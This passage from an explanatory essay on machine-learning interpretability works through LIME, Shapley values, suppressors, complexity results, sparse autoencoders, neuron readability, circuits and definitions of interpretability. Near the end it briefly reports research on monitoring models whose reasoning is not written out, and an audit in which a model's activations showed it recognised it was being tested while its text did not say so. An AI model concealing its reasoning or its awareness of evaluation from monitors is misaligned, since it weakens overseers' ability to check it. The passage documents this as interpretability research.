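Even in a perceptron, it can be hard to tell which inputs matter, because an input with a nonzero weight may never change the verdict. Suppose three inputs, each 0 or 1, have weights 5, 5 and 1, and the verdict is "yes" if the total is at least 5. The input with weight 1 never changes the verdict, because the other two add up to 0, 5 or 10. If the threshold were 6, it would change the verdict whenever the other two add up to 5. So whether a small weight matters depends on whether some combination of the other weights falls just short of the threshold,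 which is very hard to determine when there are many weights with many digits each.

Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest global sufficient reason is coNP-complete for perceptrons and multilayer networks. For decision trees it takes polynomial time, although finding the smallest reason for a single verdict is NP-complete. They explain this contrast by showing that a single verdict can have a huge number of minimal reasons, while a model whose verdict varies has only one minimal global reason. For example, if 21 people all vote yes in a majority vote, any 11 of their votes are a sufficient reason for the result, so there are 352,716 equally short reasons.

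It seems too strong to conclude from the result for perceptrons that linear models lack global interpretability, as some do. A weight of 1 raises the total by 1 in every case, even if it never changes the classification. A person who knows the weights also knows that no input can push the classification in the direction opposite to its weight, which is not guaranteed in the two-unit network.

Combining linear models quickly makes them harder to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that for ensembles, which are groups of models that vote on the verdict, finding the minimum change is NP-complete with just two linear models. The proof uses the problem of deciding whether some of a list of numbers add up to a given total. This fits the fact that two linear models can together identify an exact match, one by testing whether a sum is at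 least the total and the other by testing whether it is at most the total.

With a small fixed number of decision trees, most of the questions can still be answered in polynomial time. For neural networks, an ensemble is no harder to explain than a single network, since one can always merge it into one larger network. The paper therefore suggests using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones when interpretability matters. This may be right for computing explanations, but a person could be better off with many small trees. If each tree uses only one or two inputs, their sum is an additive model with pairwise terms, like the pneumonia model, and a person can look at its plots.

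These questions also treat every combination of inputs as possible. A sufficient reason for classifying an image as a 0 has to work even if the remaining pixels show random noise or part of a cat. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, therefore consider only inputs that a second model classifies as realistic. If that second model is a neural network, finding the minimum change for a decision tree or a perceptron becomes NP-complete, and the other questions become as hard for these models as they are for a neural network. For a perceptron, finding the minimum change is NP-complete even if the second model is also a perceptron. So a simple model can be hard to explain if its inputs follow complicated patterns.

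### How much worst-case results prove

All these results describe the worst case. Unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong, no fast method works for every network of a given type, but a particular trained network may still be easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this. Hanin and Rolnick give a reason to take it seriously, since they found that ordinary networks have far fewer pieces than the most complicated possible ones. Training on film reviews, for example, is unlikely to produce a network that encodes a Sudoku puzzle. Software for verifying networks can also answer some NP-hard questions about real ones, and Bassan, Amir and Katz suggest using it to find global sufficient reasons.

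A computer may also easily answer questions about a model that people don't understand. It can find the minimum change for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs almost instantly, but a person can't keep 10,000 weights in mind. Conversely, someone who has worked through the two-unit network can answer all of these questions about it. Complexity theory describes how the work grows as models get larger, so it doesn't apply to a single small model. Barceló and colleagues present their work as a test of whether a formal measure agrees with common beliefs, and don't claim to have found the right definition of interpretability.

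These results imply that, if P ≠ NP as is usually assumed, no program can quickly turn every ReLU network into an equivalent linear model or decision tree of manageable size. With such a program, a computer could find the minimum change for a network by converting it and then using the fast method for the simpler model, which would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The same argument applies to any other exact description that makes minimum changes easy to find. It leaves open whether people can find good descriptions of particular networks, or approximate ones, which is the aim of attribution methods and research on networks' internal circuits.

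### What linear models need in order to compete

The comparison so far assumes that both kinds of model start from the same inputs, but Lipton's point about hand-made features casts doubt on this. He cites his own work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical records, where linear models could approach the performance of recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step, only by giving up decomposability.

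The two-unit network shows how this happens. No linear model of "not" and "dull" can give an output of 1 for exactly one of the two words. If someone adds the product x₁x₂ as a third feature, a linear model can do it:

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

The added feature is easy to understand here because it only records whether both words occur. A hospital model might instead use the ratio of two laboratory values after smoothing over six hours and filling in missing measurements. The weight on that feature would be exact, but a doctor would have trouble saying what one unit of the feature means. They would also struggle to predict how the output changes when a single measurement changes, because that measurement could affect dozens of features.

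Lipton also argues that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with very many features, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. The two-unit network is an example of such a compact network, since a person can work through it in less than a minute.

His argument that deep networks have more meaningful inputs is less convincing for images, where the inputs are single pixels. Decomposability also depends on more than the inputs. We can understand the inputs of a deep network that takes plain words without knowing what its hidden units compute.

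The objection therefore weakens the case for linear models without making deep networks easier to understand. If we picture a deep network as stacked logistic regressions, the top one is also a linear model with elaborate features. The main difference is that the person who wrote the code for engineered features can usually explain what each was meant to measure, while the network's features come with no such explanation.

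## Can explanations made after training recover the relation?

A fast program that turns every network into a simple equivalent model probably can't exist, so most explanation methods leave the network as it is and describe its behaviour around one input at a time. Attribution methods do this by scoring each feature for its part in the output. LIME and Shapley values are two of the best known. We can check both by hand on the two-unit network, which outputs 1 if a review contains exactly one of the words "not" and "dull".

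### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier using only its outputs. The idea is to fit a small linear model that behaves like the classifier near one input. For a film review, it works as follows:

1. List the words in the review.
2. Make several thousand altered copies, each with some of the words removed at random.
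3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original review.
5. Use lasso to pick a small number of words, then fit a linear model to the outputs, with the presence or absence of those words as its features.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output for the copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) is the weight of a copy at distance D. The width σ controls how quickly the weights fall.

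Suppose the review is "not dull", D is the number of removed words, and σ is set so that a copy with one word missing counts half as much as the original. The best linear model then has a constant of 1.52 and a weight of −0.71 on each word.

| Words left in the copy | Weight of the copy | Network's output | Linear model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not dull" | 1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| "not" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
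| "dull" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Neither | 0.06 | 0 | 1.52 |

The negative weights correctly show that removing either word alone raises the network's output from 0 to 1, but they are badly wrong about removing both. In a review that contains "dull" without "not", LIME would give "dull" a weight of +1. A reader who saw only one of these explanations would be misled about the other review.

The weights also depend on choices that a reader may not be told about. They approach −1 when the width is very narrow and 0 when it is very wide. Ribeiro and colleagues give a formula with no constant, and fitting the example that way would reverse the sign, giving each word a weight of +0.2.

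LIME can still reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Anyone who saw this would expect the classifier to do worse on text from other sources, which they could not have predicted from its accuracy alone.

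They also describe cases where LIME can't work. If a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the colour is everywhere. If the classifier is far from linear even close to the input, no small linear model will fit, which one can detect by checking how well the linear model matches the classifier's outputs for the altered copies. To convey how the whole classifier behaves, they propose showing several explanations chosen to cover different cases. This gives a reader more examples but no rule for the inputs in between. They acknowledge that finding explanations that are both readable and true of the whole model remains a challenge.

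### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a fair way to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For a model, the players are the features. One starts from a baseline, such as an empty review, and adds the features of the actual review one at a time, noting how much the output changes with each. A feature's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. As a formula, for feature j out of n,

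φⱼ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

where S runs over the sets of features that don't include j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values.

Starting from an empty baseline, the words in "not dull" can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and "dull" then lowers it back to 0. If "dull" is added first, it raises the output to 1 and "not" lowers it back to 0. A word's Shapley value is its average change over the two orders, so each word gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0.

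The table gives the values for every possible review, first with an empty baseline and then with a baseline that weights all four combinations of words equally.

| Words in the review | Output | Values for "not" and "dull", empty baseline | Values for "not" and "dull", average baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |
| "not" | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| "dull" | 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
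| "not dull" | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.25 and −0.25 |

With an empty baseline, the two-unit network's scores for the review "not dull" are the same as those for a network that always outputs 0. Yet removing either word changes the two-unit network's output.

The scores leave out the interaction between the words. The network's outputs match the formula y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ indicate whether "not" and "dull" occur. For "not dull", each word contributes 1 by itself and the pair contributes −2. Shapley values split the −2 equally, which leaves 1 − 1 = 0 for each word. One could report a separate score for each pair, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words would again require about 50 million scores.

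A person with the scores for every possible input could recover the function exactly, because the scores for each input add up to its output minus the baseline's. But those scores would form a table with a row for every input, and an explanation is supposed to make such a table unnecessary.

Exact Shapley values are also expensive. A review with 66 words has 2⁶⁶ subsets, or about 7 × 10¹⁹. A common approximation, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to altered copies, just as LIME does, but without lasso and with different weights. As Gjølbye and colleagues write it, a copy that keeps k of n features has the weight

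(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features. The denominator is zero when k is 0 or n, which in practice means that the linear model must match the baseline and the original input exactly. For "not dull", both of those outputs are 0, so the two words' weights must add up to 0, and the best fit gives each of them 0. LIME gave each word −0.71 for the same review and the same four copies. Neither number is a mistake, since the methods answer different questions.

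### The same trouble with suppressors

Both methods also have the suppressor problem that affects the weights of linear models. If the model being explained is linear, LIME's small linear model reproduces its weights, apart from any that lasso removes. In such a model, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, if one fills in missing features without regard to the known ones. In the two-feature problem with partly predictable noise, the logistic regression has a weight of −7.0 on X₂, a feature unrelated to the target. A person whose X₂ is one unit above average therefore gets a Shapley value of −7.0 for it.

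One can instead fill in missing features with values that are likely given the known ones. Haufe and colleagues also list this version among the methods that give importance to suppressors, though they add that the result for Shapley values may depend on how one defines v(S). The suppressor X₂ can receive importance because it improves the prediction once X₁ is known, and Shapley values include the order in which X₁ comes first.

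Their list also includes permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the error grows. When the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, Wilming and colleagues' formulas give an increase in average squared error of 1.91 for shuffling X₁ and 0.51 for shuffling X₂. The partial dependence plot for X₂ is also a sloping line.

The problem can be worse for models that aren't linear. Gjølbye and colleagues construct an example from two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a disturbance d. The target is positive if the signals have the same sign. The features are

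x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d

so x₃ contains only the disturbance. The best classifier computes (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂. Close to any input, this function behaves like a linear model whose weights on the three features are s₂, s₁ and s₁ − s₂. For an input with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the weights are −1, 2 and 3, so the feature that contains no signal has the largest one.

Their remedy is to use training examples near the input to calculate the activation pattern of the small linear model that LIME or a similar method produces. In this example, the score for x₃ becomes 0. The remedy needs enough nearby training examples, which are hard to find when there are many features.

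Ribeiro and colleagues hoped that experts would use their knowledge to judge explanations. In their example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor then decides whether to trust the prediction. Suppressors make this risky because a doctor might, for example, reject the blood-pressure model for giving age a high score. Haufe and colleagues object that the LIME paper never defines which features a correct explanation should highlight, so the algorithm itself ends up defining importance. But if the question is what the model computes, a score for the suppressor is accurate, just as its weight was.

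### The impossibility theorem

Another criticism concerns only the model's behaviour, not the target. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether someone can use attribution scores to tell how a small change in a feature will affect the output. A loan applicant might want to know whether a higher income would help, or an inspector whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis.

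The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature gets the score it would get if its curve were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients average the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply each average slope by the change in that feature.

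Suppose two banks' models use only income, in thousands of dollars, to estimate the probability that an applicant will repay. Each model's estimates follow straight lines between the points in the table.

| Income | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

With only one feature, completeness determines its score. For an applicant with an income of 50, the score is 0.30 − 0 = 0.30 at both banks. Earning more would help this applicant at Bank A and hurt them at Bank B, but nobody could tell the difference from the score. Adding further curves for other features to the banks' models wouldn't change this, because linearity would keep the score for income at 0.30.

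The theorem generalises this. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a test between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". They measure how often the test gives the right answer in the worst case under each hypothesis. Tossing a coin achieves one half for both. No test that uses only the scores for one input can guarantee better results than random guessing, if these conditions hold:

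- The attribution method is complete and linear.
- The feature can vary continuously around the input. A similar proof would work for a feature with more than a few separate values.
- Some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user asks about. An all-black image or a single distant training example is enough.
- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the input with many different piecewise-linear shapes elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

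The theorem doesn't cover logistic regression, because its log-odds can't rise in one place and fall in another. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods correctly identify linear models. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete in general, or the gradient, the model's slope at the input, which correctly predicts the effect of a very small change. These local methods can still fail, for the more obvious reason that the user may ask about a change larger than the neighbourhood they describe.

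The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show that the scores are misleading for a particular trained network. Training might rarely produce a function like Bank B's. But Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both in theory for a distribution of polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets. And people draw the kind of conclusion that the theorem shows can be wrong. In a study of clinical trials, for example, researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

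They propose querying the model directly. Running Bank B's model on incomes of 45, 50 and 55 answers the applicant's question without an attribution method. The theorem also does not settle what can be learned from the scores of many applicants together. At Bank B, someone with an income of 40 gets a score of 0.50 and someone with 50 gets 0.30, so a plot of scores against income would show the fall. Such a plot works because it evaluates the model at many points, much as repeated queries do.

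### Reading the inside of a language model

Researchers also try to explain a network by what happens between input and output. This approach is especially attractive for language models, because their possible inputs are far too varied to test. At each layer, a language model represents every word or part of a word by a vector of numbers called activations. Researchers apply the same methods they use to interpret simpler models, with activations in place of words and measurements.

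A linear probe is a logistic regression that predicts some property of a text from these activations, such as whether it describes a crime. The models that predicted parts of speech from word vectors were similar probes, though not all were linear. A linear probe's weights can be misread in the same ways as any other logistic regression's, and suppressors can get large weights here too.

This matters when researchers use probes to change a model as well as to monitor it. Suppose two activations behave like X₁ and X₂ in the suppressor problem. The probe's weights are proportional to (1, −1.01), but the class averages differ only in X₁. The weights are the right direction for detecting the property, but a researcher who wants to make the activations look like those of the other class should move them along (1, 0). Moving them along the weights would also change X₂, which has the same average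 in both classes.

Probes need labelled examples, but one can instead look for activations that already have a meaning. The coordinates of a word embedding have none, because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change any prediction. That argument doesn't apply to a network's individual units, often called neurons, because each one applies a curved or bent function such as max(0, z) to its own sum. Rotating their outputs would break the network unless the rest of the calculation changed too.

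Even so, many researchers concluded that neurons were unreadable because one neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of neurons.

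### Sparse autoencoders and their maps

The sparse autoencoder is meant to separate such combinations. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, describe it as a second network that takes in N activations and reconstructs them through a hidden layer of M units, where M is larger than N. In a common form, it computes

h = max(0, Ex + b) and x̂ = Dh

where x is the list of activations, h the hidden layer and x̂ the reconstruction. Training chooses the matrices E and D and the constants b to minimise

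|x − x̂|² + λ(h₁ + h₂ + … + h_M)

The penalty works like lasso's, so only a few entries of h are above zero for any one text. Researchers call these entries features, although nobody chose them in advance. They name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Each feature also has a vector, its column of D, and people often draw these vectors as a two-dimensional map with related features close together. The map has the same limitations as a plot of word vectors.

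Features are sometimes useful for repairing a model. Lee and colleagues cite a tool that improved a model's performance on coding tasks by strengthening features related to regular expressions (patterns for searching text). But they find that interventions on features often affect several behaviours at once and work on some inputs but not on similar ones. The features also depend on the texts used to train the autoencoder. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text.

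An autoencoder also leaves out part of what the model computes. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction from a leading autoencoder of the time typically made a model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. One commenter agreed that this was a sensible way to measure the loss but added that it also matters whether people can explain the features.

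In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most neurons are readable with better tools, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the original image model. On this view, much of what looked like a mixture of unrelated concepts was a single concept that had broadened. For example, one neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair.

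In a 2023 evaluation of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 points for readability. For the newer Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. These figures are rough because they come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job, but the change since 2023 is too large to be explained by a slightly different threshold.

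Readable neurons are also useful. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For changing a model's behaviour, they worked about as well as trained methods.

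If Cammarata is right, large language models are much more decomposable than most people thought, but this wouldn't make them functionally interpretable. In the two-unit network, one unit counts how many of the words "not" and "dull" occur, and the other responds only if both do. Both descriptions are complete, but a reader still has to combine them to find out that the network responds when exactly one of the two words occurs. For a large language model, the reader would have to combine descriptions of more than a million neurons.

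### Circuits

A circuit is a set of a network's parts and their connections that produces a particular behaviour. An attribution graph is a related description for a single prompt. Its points stand for features active on that prompt, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributes to others and to the output. Of all the methods here, circuits and attribution graphs come closest to explaining how the network gets from input to output.

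Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied one small behaviour of the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it 129 questions, each with two possible answers, and it got all of them right. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers traced the fall in accuracy to the model's attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and takes more information from positions where the dot product is high. Features for harmful content in the keys interacted with a refusal feature in the query and lowered the dot products for the correct answer, so the heads took less information from it. When the researchers suppressed this one refusal feature, accuracy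 rose to 93%.

The added sentence produced errors on 67 questions, and about nine of those errors remained after the intervention. The circuit accounts for nearly nine tenths of the effect, which is strong evidence that the refusal feature matters. But the result covers one type of question in one model, and Goel and colleagues present it as preliminary. We can't infer from it how much of the model's behaviour in general anyone could explain this way.

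### When several circuits fit

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour may not be the only one that does. Suppose a network contains both versions of the two-unit network from the last section. It adds their outputs,

y = (h₁ − 2h₂) + (g₁ + g₂)

and marks a review as a complaint if y is at least 0.5. For a review with exactly one of the two words, each half contributes 1 and y is 2. For any other review, y is 0. Removing either half lowers the 2 to 1 and leaves every verdict the same. A researcher who tests a circuit by deleting everything else would find that the h units explain the behaviour perfectly. Another researcher could find the same for the g units.

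There is no contradiction here, because the network contains both mechanisms and a full account would list both. But this means that a successful test doesn't show that a circuit is complete. An engineer who deleted the h units to remove the behaviour would see no change in the verdicts. Finding both mechanisms requires deleting them separately and together, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

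The same part can also fit several descriptions. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. If a neuron makes the model choose a masculine word in Spanish, it might detect either doctors or men. Detecting doctors would be a worrying bias, while detecting men would be ordinary grammar. Finding out which it detects requires texts unlike the training data, such as texts about women who are doctors. Lee and colleagues therefore want claims about a model's internals to predict what it will do on new kinds of input.

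This is a good answer when researchers can think of inputs on which the descriptions disagree. It doesn't help when two descriptions agree on every input, as the h and g units do for yes-or-no inputs. Someone who only wants to predict the verdict can then use either, but someone who wants to edit the network needs to know which units are there. Researchers also have no agreed way to say where one circuit ends and another begins. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that they should treat this as the central problem.

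### What the laboratories now aim for

Two large research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress on a concrete task. They write that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of reasoning.

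Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models" by breaking them into readable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team's priorities shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting problems that don't appear in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey considers this urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more.

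One of the team's newer tools again gives explanations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe a list of activations in plain English and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions helped uncover cases where the activations indicated that the model was being tested but its text didn't mention this. The training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly require them to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

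## Can one definition cover all three senses?

People use "interpretability" for readable weights, plots of word vectors, attribution scores, circuits and descriptions of neurons. Several researchers have tried to cover all of these with one definition. Such a definition should at least give sensible results in three cases: the weights of the three-word logistic regression, a t-SNE plot of word vectors, and the predictor function of a deep network that classifies film reviews.

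### Understandable to a human

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) counts a system as interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand. The small logistic regression meets this definition for anyone who knows what log-odds are. The t-SNE plot meets it too easily, because the definition doesn't require the presentation to be correct, and a plot that exaggerates the gap between food words and weather words is still easy to understand. A network meets it if someone has found an understandable account of it. "Exactly one of the two words" is such an account of the two-unit network, but a deep network usually has none.

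Doshi-Velez and Kim concede that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", so they propose ways to measure interpretability instead.

| Level of evaluation | Participants | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts | The real task or part of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the help of explanations |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | People guess what a model will predict |
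| Functionally grounded | None | A formal stand-in | A researcher counts the nonzero weights |

They consider a formal stand-in most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that it works. That can be hard to show. In the apartment-price experiments, visible weights helped people guess the model's predictions when there were only two weights, but made people worse at correcting the model's large mistakes. Whether a small number of weights is a good stand-in therefore depends on the purpose.

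In one of the human-grounded tasks, people choose the better of two explanations. Given a PCA plot and a t-SNE plot, many would probably choose t-SNE for its clearly separated clusters, whether or not those clusters exist in the data. Haufe and colleagues object to relying on human judgement alone, since an expert may reject a correct explanation because it involves a pattern that nobody knew about. They also cite studies in which explanations didn't improve people's joint performance with a model. But those results are evidence against the explanations, not against application-grounded evaluation, which measures that performance.

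Doshi-Velez and Kim also suggest a way to count the kinds of interpretability. Researchers would make a large table with a row for each real task and a column for each method, and record how well people did with each combination. They could then use a statistical method to look for a few factors that explain the results. If one factor were enough, a single score for interpretability would make sense. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect several, such as how much time the user has and whether the task concerns one decision or the whole model. They warn that the table would be expensive to fill, because each cell needs an experiment in a real application.

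### Interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people making important decisions should use models that are interpretable by design. A black box is a model whose workings people can't follow. An explanation that matched a black box on every input could replace it, and any other explanation is wrong on some inputs. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation.

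*The Standard Interpretable Model* writes this approach as an optimisation problem:

minimise L(f(z; θ), y) over θ, such that f is interpretable for h

where L measures the prediction error, z is the input, y the correct answer and h the person who has to understand the model. The condition after the comma still needs a definition. Rudin treats interpretability as specific to each domain, so the condition might be a limit on the number of weights in one field and a curve that only rises in another.

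The three-word model meets this standard because its weights are the whole calculation. The deep network fails it, and the t-SNE plot also fails because an analyst makes it after training and the classifier never uses it.

Haufe and colleagues object that people who call linear and additive models interpretable rarely say which conclusions a reader may draw from them. For example, a suppressor variable can have a large weight without being related to the target. But Rudin specifies that "explanation" in her paper means an understanding of how a model works, not of how the world works. Suppressors therefore don't refute her position, though they do limit what a doctor can learn about patients from such a model.

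### The cost of answering questions

Barceló and colleagues give a fully mathematical definition. For a given question, such as the minimum change that reverses a verdict, one type of model is strictly more interpretable than another if:

- the problem of answering the question for the first type belongs to a complexity class K₁;
- the same problem for the second type is at least as hard as every problem in a class K₂;
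- K₁ is strictly contained in K₂, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

This definition compares whole types of model, so it can't be used to judge the three-word model or the two-unit network individually. Under it, linear models are more interpretable than networks on two of the three main questions. The definition doesn't apply to a t-SNE plot, because the plot has no outputs to ask about.

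Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking depends on the choice of questions, and they call for a more general approach that doesn't. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, 2025) shows that additive models have no fixed place in the ranking, because how hard it is to compute explanations for them depends on the set of possible inputs, the kind of curves the model uses, and whether it outputs a number or a class.

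The kind of output can affect how hard Shapley values are to compute. If the features are independent and the model outputs the sum of its curves, a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the curve's average height, which a computer can find from that curve alone. If the model outputs only whether the sum is above a threshold, the Shapley value depends on how often the other features bring the sum close enough to the threshold for this feature to change the output. Computing that can require counting combinations, as in the knapsack problem.

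Explaining a small model can still take a lot of computation. Bassan and colleagues find that explaining an ensemble can remain intractable even if each member is drastically smaller.

### Agreement between model and user

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as "inference equivariance". A model m is interpretable for a user h, by way of a translation τ, if

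τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x

The user h is represented by a function, which is the user's own way of getting from a description of the input to an answer. The left side runs the model and translates its output into the user's terms. The right side translates the input first and lets the user work out the answer. For the two-unit network and the review "not dull", the two routes look like this:

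```
 (x₁, x₂) = (1, 1)  ── network m ──►  y = 0
        │                               │
  translation τ                   translation τ
        ▼                               ▼
 contains "not"     ── reader h ──►  not a complaint
   and "dull"
```

Mathematicians say such a diagram commutes if both routes lead to the same result. A reader who knows the rule "exactly one of the two words" correctly predicts the network's answer in all four cases, so the network is completely interpretable for that reader. The definition allows degrees, so the network is partially interpretable for a reader who thinks the rule is "at least one of the two words" and gets three of the four cases right.

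By this definition, the three-word logistic regression is completely interpretable for anyone who can add up its weights, and equally so for someone who has never seen the weights and has only a table of its eight possible outputs. The definition depends only on how closely the user's answers match the model's, so it belongs to the third sense of interpretability, understanding the relation between inputs and outputs.

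The definition also applies to a plot if someone first chooses a question. Suppose m gives each word's nearest neighbour in the full space and h gives the nearest neighbour that a viewer sees on the plot. The degree of interpretability is then the share of words for which m and h agree. This is a sensible way to grade a t-SNE plot, though the grade depends on the question chosen.

Barbiero and colleagues point out that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. The easiest choice is a user who computes the same function as the model, so someone who runs a deep network on a laptop and reads out the answers meets the definition. They reply that interpretability is relative to a user, and that not every user can easily understand every interpretable function.

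The reply is consistent, but it leaves out most of what people want from interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues say their definition formalises earlier ones, including the idea that a user can "correctly and efficiently predict the method's results". Their formula requires the user's predictions to be correct, but it doesn't require the user to make them efficiently.

Checking the definition is also impractical, because agreement on some inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on the rest. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible values. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which would actually take about 270 pixels.)

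Their solution is to describe each input by a few concepts. Suppose a network reduces every film review to six yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the reviewer praises the acting, and bases its verdict only on these. Formally, the condition is

I(Y; Xⱼ | C) = 0 for every word Xⱼ

where Y is the verdict, C is the set of concepts, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Once someone knows the six concepts, no individual word provides further information about the verdict. A person then has to check only 2⁶ = 64 cases.

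However, someone also has to check that the network's concept "praises the acting" matches what a reader understands by the phrase, and the network still computes that concept from thousands of words. In practice, researchers train the concepts to match a reference, such as people's labels. This shows agreement on the labelled reviews, but Barbiero and colleagues consider agreement on examples insufficient.

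### Three premises about the user

*The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero and several of the same colleagues, adds a condition about effort. It describes a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to judge how far each applies, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it satisfies three premises:

1. The model and the user agree on the meaning of each concept.
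2. Fixing the concepts fixes the model's output.
3. The model combines concepts only in ways that the user can feasibly work through.

The paper turns each premise into a mathematical condition. The first condition is that any change to the input that raises the user's score for a concept must also raise the model's score, though not necessarily by the same amount.

The textbook's six-feature model shows how a linear model can violate this. A reader might take the count of positive words as a measure of how positive the review is. Adding the sentence "What a great way to waste an evening" makes the review less positive to the reader, but it raises the count because it contains "great". The three-word model satisfies all three premises, since the reader's judgment of whether "excellent" occurs matches the model's input, the output depends only on the three words, and anyone can add up three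 weights. A version with 10,000 words satisfies the first two premises but not the third.

A t-SNE plot doesn't meet the conditions because its axes don't correspond to any concepts, and because the classifier's output can depend on parts of the vectors that the plot distorts or leaves out. An ordinary deep network doesn't meet them either, but the paper offers two ways to build one that does. Designers can penalise violations during training, which encourages the network to meet the conditions, or build the conditions into its architecture, which guarantees that it meets them. The paper reports that language models built on these principles perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design".

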